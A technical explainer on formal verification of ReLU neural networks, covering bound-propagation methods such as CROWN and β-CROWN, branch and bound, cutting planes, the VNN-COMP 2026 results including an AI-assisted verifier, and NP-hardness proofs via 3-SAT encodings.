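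Shared variables are especially useful for comparing two runs of a network, because subtracting one run from the other cancels whatever they have in common. Athavale and colleagues used this to check *global robustness*, which covers all pairs of similar inputs, not only those near one chosen input. They require the two answers to agree whenever the network is highly confident in both. Their tool handled networks with one layer of 500 ReLU neurons or six layers of 50, whereas the best earlier tool for such properties had reached 15 neurons.

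### What the bounds cost

In a network with L layers of n neurons each, an ordinary run, or *forward pass*, takes about n² multiplications per layer, or L·n² in total. Computing interval bounds takes about twice as many, because each neuron needs two weighted sums instead of one.

CROWN can bound a single output with about as much computation as a forward pass, but only if it already has the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. To get good values for these, it has to repeat the backward calculation for the neurons of each hidden layer in turn, so the total computation grows roughly as L²·n³. For an ACAS Xu network, this is equivalent to about 200 forward passes, which is still very little computation. α-CROWN repeats the calculation at each step of the gradient ascent and also has to compute the gradient. It needs less computation if it improves only the slopes for the final output and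 leaves the bounds for the hidden neurons unchanged.

A zonotope needs roughly one forward pass for each variable. It starts with one variable per input and gains one for each unstable neuron, so a 32 by 32 pixel colour image needs up to 3,072 variables before the first layer.

| Method | Limits on y | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | 2 forward passes |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | one forward pass per variable |
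| CROWN with α = 1 | −2 to 3 | grows as L²·n³ |
| α-CROWN | 0 to 3 | CROWN's cost for each step, or less |
| True range | 0 to 2 | |

Methods that take more computation don't always give tighter bounds. Here, intervals give a tighter lower bound than CROWN with α = 1. A tool can compute both and keep the tighter one.

### Why none of them gets below 3

Three of these methods give the same upper limit, 3, and tuning them would not lower it. Hadi Salman and colleagues described the general problem in 2019 and called it the *convex relaxation barrier*. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU between −2 and 2 is a triangle with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). Any method that replaces each neuron with its own convex set must therefore allow every point in this triangle.

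At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both weighted sums are 1 and both neurons output 1. But the triangle also contains the point (1, 1.5), so the method has to allow an output of 1.5 from each neuron, which makes y = 3. A linear program that uses the whole triangle for each neuron allows the same point, which is why the relaxed mixed-integer program for this network also gave 3. The property y ≤ 2.5 is true, but SuperSimple would return "unknown". It could not find a counterexample, CROWN would give an upper limit of 3, and α-CROWN could not improve on this because the upper limit does not depend on the lower lines.

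A constraint that links the two neurons removes the problem. Since neither output can exceed the absolute value of its weighted sum,

h1 + h2 ≤ |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| = 2·max(|x1|, |x2|) ≤ 2.

This excludes the impossible combination in which both neurons output 1.5, and it proves y ≤ 2. A constraint of this type is called a *multi-neuron relaxation*. In this small network the constraint is already the result we want, but in a real network it would usually apply to neurons in the middle, and the verifier would still have to calculate its effect on the output.

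Useful constraints of this kind are hard to find without a lot of computation. A layer of 50 neurons has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and most will contribute little to the limit that matters. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, note that existing methods compute joint constraints for all neurons, solve mixed-integer programs, or can start only after the verifier has begun to split. Their method computes single-neuron limits first and then selects a few neurons for joint constraints. It selects them using rules that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split on, because these rules already identify neurons whose approximation is too loose. The final limits are never looser than the single-neuron ones.

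Adding the method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more queries and cut its running time by 17% in tests of local robustness on fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. So a small number of joint constraints can save more time than they take to handle. However, the tests compared the method only with other bounding methods within Marabou, so the results don't show how much it would add to a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which already adds extra linear constraints during its search.

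### How far cheap bounds go

SuperSimple settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 46%, and came ninth of 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164. Most of the difference was in proofs. SuperSimple's basic gradient search found most of the known counterexamples (1,007, against 1,182 for the winner), but its bounds without splitting produced only 544 proofs, little more than a quarter of the winner's 1,982.

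The total also depends heavily on one benchmark, SafeNLP, in which a small network classifies sentences. SafeNLP contributes 1,080 instances, nearly a third of the track, and over half of SuperSimple's results. Without it, SuperSimple's share falls to 32%, while the winner's is still 91%.

The table gives the proofs and counterexamples for SuperSimple first and α,β-CROWN second.

| Benchmark | Task of the networks | Proofs | Counterexamples |
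|---|---|---|---|
| Malbeware | classify malware | 120 / 121 | 29 / 29 |
| Dist Shift | detect unusual inputs | 53 / 64 | 8 / 8 |
| CORA | classify images | 21 / 25 | 126 / 127 |
| SafeNLP | classify sentences | 161 / 418 | 662 / 662 |
| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft | 54 / 139 | 38 / 47 |
| LinearizeNN | imitate a controller | 14 / 59 | 1 / 1 |
| NN4Sys | make estimates for computer systems | 26 / 194 | 0 / 0 |
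| CIFAR-100 | classify images | 0 / 127 | 33 / 33 |
| TinyImageNet | classify images | 0 / 139 | 35 / 38 |
| Certified training | classify images | 0 / 27 | 11 / 11 |

SuperSimple settled no instances on eight further benchmarks. It also gave 14 answers that the organisers counted as wrong, all on networks that encode logic puzzles.

Malbeware is close to the kind of overly easy benchmark that SuperSimple was meant to expose. α,β-CROWN typically needed about a third of a second per proof, using a graphics processor. SuperSimple ran without one and usually took about 21 seconds, probably spending much of that time searching for counterexamples. Two proofs took 37 seconds, perhaps because CROWN's bounds were too loose and SuperSimple had to go on to α-CROWN. SuperSimple failed to settle only one instance, which took α,β-CROWN 35 seconds, about a hundred times as long as usual, and which only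 one other tool settled.

The zeros for image classifiers may partly reflect time limits and difficult instances. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet allowed an average of about 100 seconds per instance, and bounds for networks with millions of weights are slow to compute without a graphics processor, so SuperSimple may have run out of time on some instances for which its bounds would have been tight enough. The certified-training benchmark uses networks trained in a way that tightens their bounds, but its developers deliberately chose difficult instances. They sorted candidates by how long α,β-CROWN took to settle them, and only 12 of the 60 they selected had been settled within ten seconds.

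Network size is a poor predictor of whether fast bounds will be enough. The malware classifiers have between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs, and SuperSimple proved nearly every true property. The SafeNLP network has only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, yet SuperSimple missed more than 60% of the properties that other verifiers proved. The number of unstable neurons in the region, how strongly they affect the output, and how close the output comes to its limit all matter more than size. The ACAS Xu networks have just 300 neurons, but property 1 allows any direction to the intruder and any heading. SuperSimple proved none of the 45 instances that appear to correspond to this property, while PyRAT, which can split the input region, proved them all.

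## The α,β-CROWN verifier: branch and bound on larger networks

α,β-CROWN begins with the same bounds as SuperSimple, which computes them with a software library written by α,β-CROWN's developers. When the bounds are too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each of them. Splitting accounts for much of its lead over SuperSimple in proofs, although α,β-CROWN also had a graphics processor.

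Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads the project. According to the university's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, the group began work on the tool in 2020 and won the competition for the fourth time in a row in 2024. It won again in 2025 and 2026.

### Bound, split and repeat

*Branch and bound* works on a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. For a property of the form "y is at most c", the verifier repeats these steps:

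1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute an upper limit on y.
2. If the limit is c or less, this subproblem is finished.
3. If not, try to find a counterexample. If there is one, stop and report "violated".
4. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and put two new subproblems on the list, one with the neuron on and one with it off.

Once the list is empty, the property holds for the whole region, because each split covers every input.

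For the small network, CROWN gave y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. The verifier now splits on the first neuron, whose weighted sum is x1 + x2.

- **Off (x1 + x2 ≤ 0).** Here h1 = 0, so y = h2. The upper line for the second neuron gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which is enough.
- **On (x1 + x2 ≥ 0).** Here h1 = x1 + x2, so y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. At x1 = x2 = 1 this is still 3, and the verifier has to split on the second neuron too.
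  - With both neurons on, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
  - With only the first on, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

Together, the three final subproblems, or *leaves*, prove the property. The verifier did not need to split on the second neuron in the "off" half. Most of the computation saved comes from stopping early like this. If a network has 40 unstable neurons and a branch ends after ten splits, the verifier avoids checking up to 2³⁰ on/off patterns, about a billion.

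Each split leaves one fewer undecided neuron. When none are left, a linear program gives the exact answer, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. Rudy Bunel and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that earlier exact verifiers, including Reluplex, also fit this scheme. The verifiers differ mainly in how they compute bounds and choose splits.

### Adding the split to the bound

Splitting on a neuron makes it linear in each subproblem and restricts the inputs, for example to those with x1 + x2 ≤ 0. CROWN uses the linearity but ignores the constraint on the inputs. It works back to the inputs and then substitutes the limits on each one separately, which allows the whole square again. A linear program could include the missing constraint, but solving one for every subproblem is slow.

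β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2021, includes the constraint by means of a multiplier. Suppose we want the maximum of x1 + x2 over the square when x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The answer is obviously 0, but the limits on x1 and x2 alone give 2. Now take any β that is not negative. Because x1 + x2 is at most 0, the term −β(x1 + x2) is at least 0, and adding it can only make the expression larger:

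x1 + x2 ≤ (x1 + x2) − β(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)(x1 + x2).

Over the square, the right-hand side is at most 2·|1 − β|. This gives a limit of 2 with β = 0, 1 with β = 0.5, and 0 with β = 1. With β = 2 the limit is 2 again, which is loose but still valid. The program can therefore adjust β by gradient steps, as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes, and stop after any step with a valid limit.

In the small network, β improves a lower limit but not the upper ones. When the first neuron is on, setting α = 0 for the second gives y ≥ x1 + x2, which can be as low as −2 in the square. In this half x1 + x2 can't be negative, so subtracting β(x1 + x2) keeps the limit valid, and β = 1 raises it to 0, the true minimum.

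In a deeper network, each split neuron has its own β, and the verifier adds the extra term when the backward calculation reaches that neuron's layer. With the best possible α and β, the bound would equal that of a linear program with the same limits l and u for the hidden neurons. In practice, the verifier stops after a limited number of steps, so its bound is slightly looser.

β-CROWN runs well on graphics processors, which are fast at doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Computing a β-CROWN bound consists mostly of multiplying by the network's weight matrices. All subproblems share these weights and differ only in the fixed neurons and the values of α and β, so the program can bound many subproblems in one pass. The simplex method is much harder to run this way because each step depends on the one before and different subproblems need different steps. β-CROWN may need more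 splits than a method that solves every linear program exactly, but each subproblem takes far less time.

α,β-CROWN doesn't use this method for everything. For smaller networks it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, with limits from α-CROWN, and it can split the input region instead of the neurons. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample.

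### Cutting planes

A *cutting plane*, or *cut*, is an extra linear inequality that rules out impossible combinations. Cuts often link several neurons, as multi-neuron relaxations do. GCP-CROWN (2022) gives each cut its own multiplier, like β, so bound propagation can use cuts without a linear-programming solver.

BICCOS (2024) obtains cuts from the search itself. Let r5 be 1 if neuron 5 is on and 0 if it is off, and likewise for the other neurons. Suppose the verifier has finished a subproblem in which neurons 5 and 9 are on and neuron 12 is off. No counterexample can have this combination, so every counterexample satisfies

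r5 + r9 − r12 ≤ 1.

The excluded combination gives 2, and all others give at most 1. The cut applies everywhere in the search. If neurons 5 and 9 are on in another branch, r12 must be 1, so neuron 12 is on and needs no split. Where the verifier has not yet split these neurons, the relaxation lets each r take values between 0 and 1, and the cut can still tighten the bound.

Shorter cuts exclude more patterns. With 20 unstable neurons, a cut on three of them excludes 2¹⁷ patterns, and a cut on two excludes 2¹⁸. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) shortens cuts using facts collected before the search. The program fixes each unstable neuron on and then off, computes quick bounds, and records the consequences. For example, if turning neuron 5 on forces neuron 9 on, the cut above doesn't need r9 and becomes r5 − r12 ≤ 0.

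Sometimes one of a neuron's two states cannot contain a counterexample. In the small network, turning either neuron off gives y ≤ 2. Any counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would therefore need both neurons on, but then y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, so the property holds. With only two neurons, this takes as many bound calculations as ordinary splitting, or slightly more. In a large network, ruling out a state this way can shorten thousands of branches. Davis and Wu tested the method in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN and proved up to 34% more properties, though the typical gain will be smaller.

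### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a similar idea from logic called conflict-driven clause learning. A SAT solver searches for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. When the values it has assigned lead to a contradiction, it identifies the ones responsible and adds a *clause* that forbids that combination for the rest of the search.

In NeuralSAT, the true-or-false variables are the on-or-off states of neurons. Bound propagation checks whether the states chosen so far still allow a counterexample. If they don't, the program learns a clause such as "neuron 5 is off, or neuron 9 is off, or neuron 12 is on". The clause excludes the same patterns as the BICCOS cut. A SAT solver uses the clause to deduce the states of further neurons, while α,β-CROWN can also use the cut to tighten its numerical bounds.

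### Splitting curved functions

Functions such as sigmoid, sine and squaring have no "on" and "off" states to split between, so GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles them, splits the range of a neuron's weighted sum instead. For example, the best straight line above z² for z between −2 and 2 is the constant 4, which is 4 too high at z = 0. If we split the range at 0, we can use −2z for the negative half and 2z for the positive half. These lines are never more than 1 too high, so halving the range reduces the largest error to a quarter.

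However, the error never reaches zero, whereas one split makes a ReLU exact. If the output's true maximum equals the limit to be proved, the verifier may keep splitting forever.

The electricity-grid benchmark includes squares, sines and sigmoids. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of its 69 instances, compared with 48 for NeuralSAT and 40 for PyRAT. It settled only 123 of 200 instances for vision transformers, which are image classifiers whose layers multiply computed values by one another.

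### Which neuron to split

Splitting on a neuron that hardly affects the output can double the work, because each half is about as hard as the original problem and the verifier has to solve both. Such a split adds the most work near the start of the search, because everything after it has to be done twice.

BaBSR, a common rule, uses a neuron's limits and the surrounding weights to estimate how much splitting that neuron would improve the bound. The estimate is quick enough to compute for every unstable neuron. Filtered smart branching takes the few neurons with the best estimates, tries splitting each, and keeps the split that gives the best bounds.

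Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead when choosing a neuron to split. For each candidate, they split once, choose a second neuron in each half, and split again. With ten candidates, as in their tests with Marabou, each decision takes 60 rounds of bound propagation, so they do this only near the start and then return to a faster rule.

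In Marabou, the method scores a split by how many other neurons it settles in each half. If those numbers are a and b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). Settling nine neurons in one half and one in the other gives 0.8, while settling five in each gives 2.3. The formula favours even splits because an uneven one leaves one half almost as difficult as before. In α,β-CROWN, the score is based on the bounds instead. At best, the method solved 57% more instances.

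*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) combines β-CROWN with an optimiser that looks for the input with the worst output. The optimiser represents each ReLU exactly by writing its weighted sum as z = p − q, where p and q are non-negative and at least one is zero, so p is the ReLU's output. Any solution it finds therefore corresponds to a real run of the network, up to small numerical errors. *E-Globe* then uses the pattern of on and off ReLUs in that run to help choose which neuron to split.

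The search also provides a safety margin. For the small network, the upper limit on the output after splitting is 2, and the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 reaches it, so the largest output is exactly 0.5 below the permitted 2.5. On two standard sets of small images, Li and colleagues got closer to the worst case than projected gradient descent. They report large speed-ups over mixed-integer programming, but mixed-integer programming is not the fastest method for such networks.

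### How the competition works

All tools in VNN-COMP run on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. In 2026 a team could choose 64 processor cores without a graphics processor, 32 cores with one, or 8 cores with an older one. Ten of the 13 teams, including the top eight, chose the 32-core machine.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally total no more than six hours. There is no bonus for finishing early. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the teams vote for it. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks, and an extended track had six others with 245 instances.

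For each benchmark, the organisers convert the points into a score out of 100, relative to the tool with the most points, so every benchmark counts equally whatever its size. One of the 12 cersyve instances is worth 8.3 in the final score, while one of SafeNLP's 1,080 is worth 0.09.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled, of 3,373 | Score, of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) | 2,344.0 |
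| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) | 1,725.5 |

α,β-CROWN had the top score, alone or shared, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, and on all six in the extended track. Of the 209 instances it failed to settle, 200 came from image classifiers, including 77 from the vision transformers.

NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong, 86 of them on SafeNLP, where it scored zero despite 963 correct answers. Without the penalties for these answers, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

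The vision-transformer scores look odd. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark to 61.5. But on CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The vision-transformer benchmark's creators had removed most instances with counterexamples, so an incorrect claim of proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, is some evidence that these results depend more on the method than on one team's program. It is a separate implementation of similar techniques and supports only ReLU networks. It averaged 91 out of 100 on the 11 benchmarks it entered and placed seventh.

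### A verifier written with an AI coding assistant

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people make by telling an AI model what they want instead of writing the code themselves.

In their description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, they list mostly known methods: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's adjustable slopes. The exception is a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, which they call "maybe new".

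Vibecheck, an AI-written tool, also did well on benchmarks that were new or revised for 2026. It had the top score, alone or shared, on five of the eight such benchmarks across the two tracks. Its lowest score among the eight was 76, on a task that compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks. These results don't suggest that the tool does well mainly on older benchmarks, which were available during its development.

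The organisers found no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN. This is reassuring, but it does not prove that Vibecheck is correct, because the competition can expose a false "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample.

### Why the number of parameters says little about difficulty

The table shows how many instances two of the leading tools settled on networks of very different sizes.

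| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone controller) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

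The smallest network in the table was the hardest for PyRAT, which found eight counterexamples but proved none of the network's properties. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them.

The width of the input region explains part of this. The controller's properties cover large parts of its state space. For VGGNet-16, an image classifier, some properties allow only one pixel to change, although others allow all of them to. The TLL networks can be very large, but they have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the region into small boxes.

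The ReluSplitter benchmark shows the effect of unstable neurons by rewriting networks so that they have more of them but still compute the same function. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on. We can replace its output by

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which equals z for every input. But now there are two unstable neurons where there was a stable one. SuperSimple, which can't split, proved only 28 of the benchmark's 96 true properties, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96.

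A network's training can affect verification time more than the width of the region does. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, using 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For a network trained for changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, the verifier timed out on 658 images. For another with the same type of architecture, trained for changes of up to 8/255, it timed out on 134, even though the regions were four times as wide in every direction. Training for the larger changes probably left fewer unstable neurons, but it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 84% to 57%.

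### What the ranking doesn't measure

Teams can tune their tools for each benchmark. In the 2025 competition, they chose their settings before the organisers released the final test sets, but they knew what kind of task to expect (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). NNV's developers write that they adapt their approach to each benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning. The results therefore show what experts can achieve with their own tools, and a new user with an unfamiliar network may do much worse. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues suggest, among other changes, less tuning in future competitions.

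The percentages also depend on how the benchmarks' creators selected the instances. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple CROWN-like method could verify and images for which a gradient search with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that CROWN could verify but kept some with known counterexamples. This selection makes the benchmarks better at separating strong tools, but 80% on CIFAR-100 doesn't mean that α,β-CROWN could settle 80% of ordinary images.

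α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24 main-track benchmarks, one of them jointly with other researchers. This gave them no advantage over Vibecheck, which scored slightly higher on those seven taken together. But about half of α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT comes from them.

The competition has no fixed set of tasks for comparing one year with the next. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, and some of the tasks changed. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress. For now, the closest thing to a fixed reference is NeuralSAT, because both years' reports list the same version of its code. It came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, but the tasks and competitors also changed, so this doesn't show how much the other tools improved.

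## Logic puzzles written as networks: why exact verification is hard

For the competition benchmark SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logic puzzles of a kind known as 3-SAT and wrote each one directly as a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, without any training. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and Manino knew which ones, so the benchmark can expose verifiers that give wrong answers. It also illustrates why exact verification is hard in general. A verifier that was fast on every network could solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, and nobody knows how to do that.

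### 3-SAT and NP-completeness

A 3-SAT puzzle, or formula, consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of *clauses*. Each clause, such as "A or B or not C", joins three *literals* with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is *satisfiable* if some choice of truth values makes every clause true.

The example clause fails for only one of the eight combinations, when A and B are false and C is true. But many clauses together can conflict. A formula with all eight possible clauses on A, B and C is unsatisfiable, because every combination breaks exactly one of them. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰.

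Checking a proposed solution is easy, even when finding one is hard. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that it belongs to NP and that a computer can translate any other problem in NP into a 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

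Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is also in NP. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, summarises the standard argument, which involves guessing which neurons are on and which constraint fails, then solving a linear program. Proving a property means showing that no counterexample exists, and nobody knows a general way to make such proofs always short and quick to check.

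### One clause, one neuron

To show that verification is NP-complete, we also need to translate 3-SAT into it. Katz and colleagues did this in the Reluplex paper, and their constructions inspired Manino's. His networks have one input per variable, two outputs, and a hidden layer with one neuron per clause and two per variable. The encoding below has the same numbers of neurons and outputs.

Let the inputs a, b and c stand for A, B and C, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The literals of "A or B or not C" add up to a + b + (1 − c), and the clause is true if this sum is at least 1. Its neuron computes the shortfall:

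ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(c − a − b).

This is 1 when A and B are false and C is true, and 0 for the other seven combinations. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

But the inputs of a network can take any value between 0 and 1. If all of them are 0.5, the literals of every clause add up to 1.5, and y1 is 1 for every formula, even an unsatisfiable one. The other neurons prevent this. For each variable, the network computes

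ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1),

which is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1, and positive everywhere in between, with a peak of 0.5 in the middle. The second output, y2, is the sum of these terms. It is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

We ask a verifier to prove that no input gives both y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. The counterexamples are exactly the puzzle's solutions. For the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses, the network has 14 hidden neurons. At each of the eight corners of the input cube y1 is 0, and at the centre y1 is 1 but y2 is 1.5, so none of these points breaks the property. Translating a puzzle into a network takes very little time, so a verifier that always finished in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

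### How the verifiers did

Manino's formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable, and the verifiers had about 100 seconds for each formula. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright determined whether each of the 100 formulas had a solution. PyRAT found solutions to all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 39 of the other 50 unsatisfiable. NNV and its successor n2v also found solutions to all the satisfiable formulas, but did not prove any of the others unsatisfiable.

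Splitting is very effective on networks like these. If a verifier splits on the neuron ReLU(2a − 1), then in the "off" half the term for a equals a, and y2 ≤ 0 forces a = 0. In the "on" half the term equals 1 − a, which forces a = 1. One split is therefore the same as trying both values of A, false and true, and the clauses may then determine other variables. Dedicated SAT solvers work in a similar way and usually need well under a second for random formulas with 100 variables. The perfect scores are thus compatible with NP-completeness, which concerns how the time grows as formulas get larger.

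A tool that bounds the two outputs separately could not prove anything with the encoding above unless it split, because y1 reaches 1 at the centre and y2 reaches 0 at the corners. SuperSimple never splits, yet the organisers credited it with 31 proofs. It also gave 14 wrong answers here, so some of the 31 may have been right by luck, unless Manino's formulas are easier to bound.

### One hidden layer

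Limiting the network's depth doesn't remove the difficulty, since the encoding above has only one hidden layer. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the original NP-completeness proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with one layer and for simple properties.

A single output is also enough. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses four neurons per clause. Three of them compute ReLU(literal − 1/2), one for each literal, and the output adds their values with weight 2/3. The fourth computes ReLU(average of the three literals − 1/3), and the output subtracts its value.

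| True literals | Three literal neurons | Fourth neuron | Total for the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

Every true clause adds 1/3, however many of its literals are true. With all inputs at 0.5, a clause contributes −1/6, so undecided inputs lower the output. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. For a formula with m clauses, the largest output is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. The formula is satisfiable if and only if the output can reach m/3.

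### Random noise on the weights

Hard networks might depend on very precise weights, such as exactly 2/3, in which case a little noise could make them easy to verify. Noise has a similar effect on the simplex method, which takes extremely long on some specially constructed linear programs. Adding random noise to the numbers in any linear program makes the method's expected running time polynomial, which helps explain why it works so well in practice.

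Soltanalian shows that exact verification has no such general guarantee. In his model, an opponent chooses a network, and independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is then added to every weight and constant. The results are rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and limited to the range from −2 to 2. If a sound and complete verifier had an expected running time polynomial in the size of the network, the number of bits and 1/σ, whatever network the opponent chose, then every problem in NP would have a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with a small chance of error. Most researchers consider that about as unlikely as P = NP. The result holds even when σ is 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) and the networks have one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, at most three inputs per hidden neuron, and weights between −1 and 1 before the noise is added.

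The proof needs a large gap between "yes" and "no". If only one clause must remain false, the largest output is just 1/3 below m/3, and noise on thousands of weights could cover this difference. Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem by Johan Håstad, from which it follows that it is NP-hard even to distinguish two extreme cases:

1. The formula is satisfiable, and the largest output is m/3.
2. Every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, and the largest output is at most 0.3m.

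He puts the limit for the property halfway between them, at 19m/60, which leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on either side. The network has at most 14m + 4 weights and constants, and the combined noise on them moves the output by less than 0.01m on average at any input. Because the margin and this bound both grow in proportion to m, the margin stays larger than the typical effect of the noise for formulas of any size. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 1 in 2,900 for 64 clauses. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore almost always tell the two cases apart.

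The noise in this theorem is small compared with the weights, and the opponent chooses the network. Soltanalian points out that the theorem doesn't imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise can't help a particular verifier.

### Few inputs

The SAT encodings need a separate input for each variable, so they don't show that verification is hard for networks with few inputs. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, the neurons' boundaries cut the input space into at most roughly n^d pieces, and a verifier can check each one. For 1,000 neurons, this limit is about a million pieces with two inputs and about 10⁶⁰ with 20.

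A better method might take something like 2^d·n² steps, where the number of inputs, d, affects only the factor in front and not the power of n. For 20 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this would be about 10¹² steps, which is feasible. A problem that has such a method is called *fixed-parameter tractable*. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) answered the open question of whether verification is fixed-parameter tractable in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

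They study a special case of verification: given a ReLU network with one output and d inputs that can take any value, can the output be positive? For networks with ℓ layers, where ℓ is at least 2 and includes the output layer, they prove that this problem is *W[ℓ − 1]-hard* with respect to d. Researchers believe that problems hard for any class in the W-hierarchy are not fixed-parameter tractable, so a method like the one above almost certainly does not exist, even for one hidden layer. They also prove a more precise result under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT with v variables needs time exponential in v in the worst case. If the hypothesis holds, then for any fixed number of layers, the exponent of n in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d. Going through the pieces one by one is therefore essentially optimal in the worst case.

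The proof translates a different puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find k points in a graph that are all connected to one another. The difficult part was building a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k, however large the graph is.

For a small fixed number of inputs, n^d is polynomial, which fits the good results on networks with two inputs. But this holds only if the number of layers is also fixed. Froese and colleagues show that if it can grow, the question is NP-hard even for a single input. A layer can fold an interval in half, so that pairs of points give the same value, and ten such layers can turn one line into a zigzag with 1,024 pieces.

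Approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time bounding method must therefore be very loose on some networks. This result covers more methods than the convex relaxation barrier, which limits only one family.

### Uncertain weights

Weights can also change after training, for example when radiation flips a bit in memory or when analog hardware stores them imprecisely. The verifier must then determine whether any weights within given ranges could make the network unsafe. In Soltanalian's model, by contrast, the noise is random and the verifier is given the resulting weights before it starts.

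Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is *∃ℝ-complete*, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃ℝ contains NP, and researchers believe it is larger. The result holds even for networks without any ReLU, whose neurons just pass on their weighted sums. With fixed weights, such networks are easy to verify because the whole network is one linear function. The result also holds when each weight's range is narrow, with a width that shrinks as a power of the problem's size.

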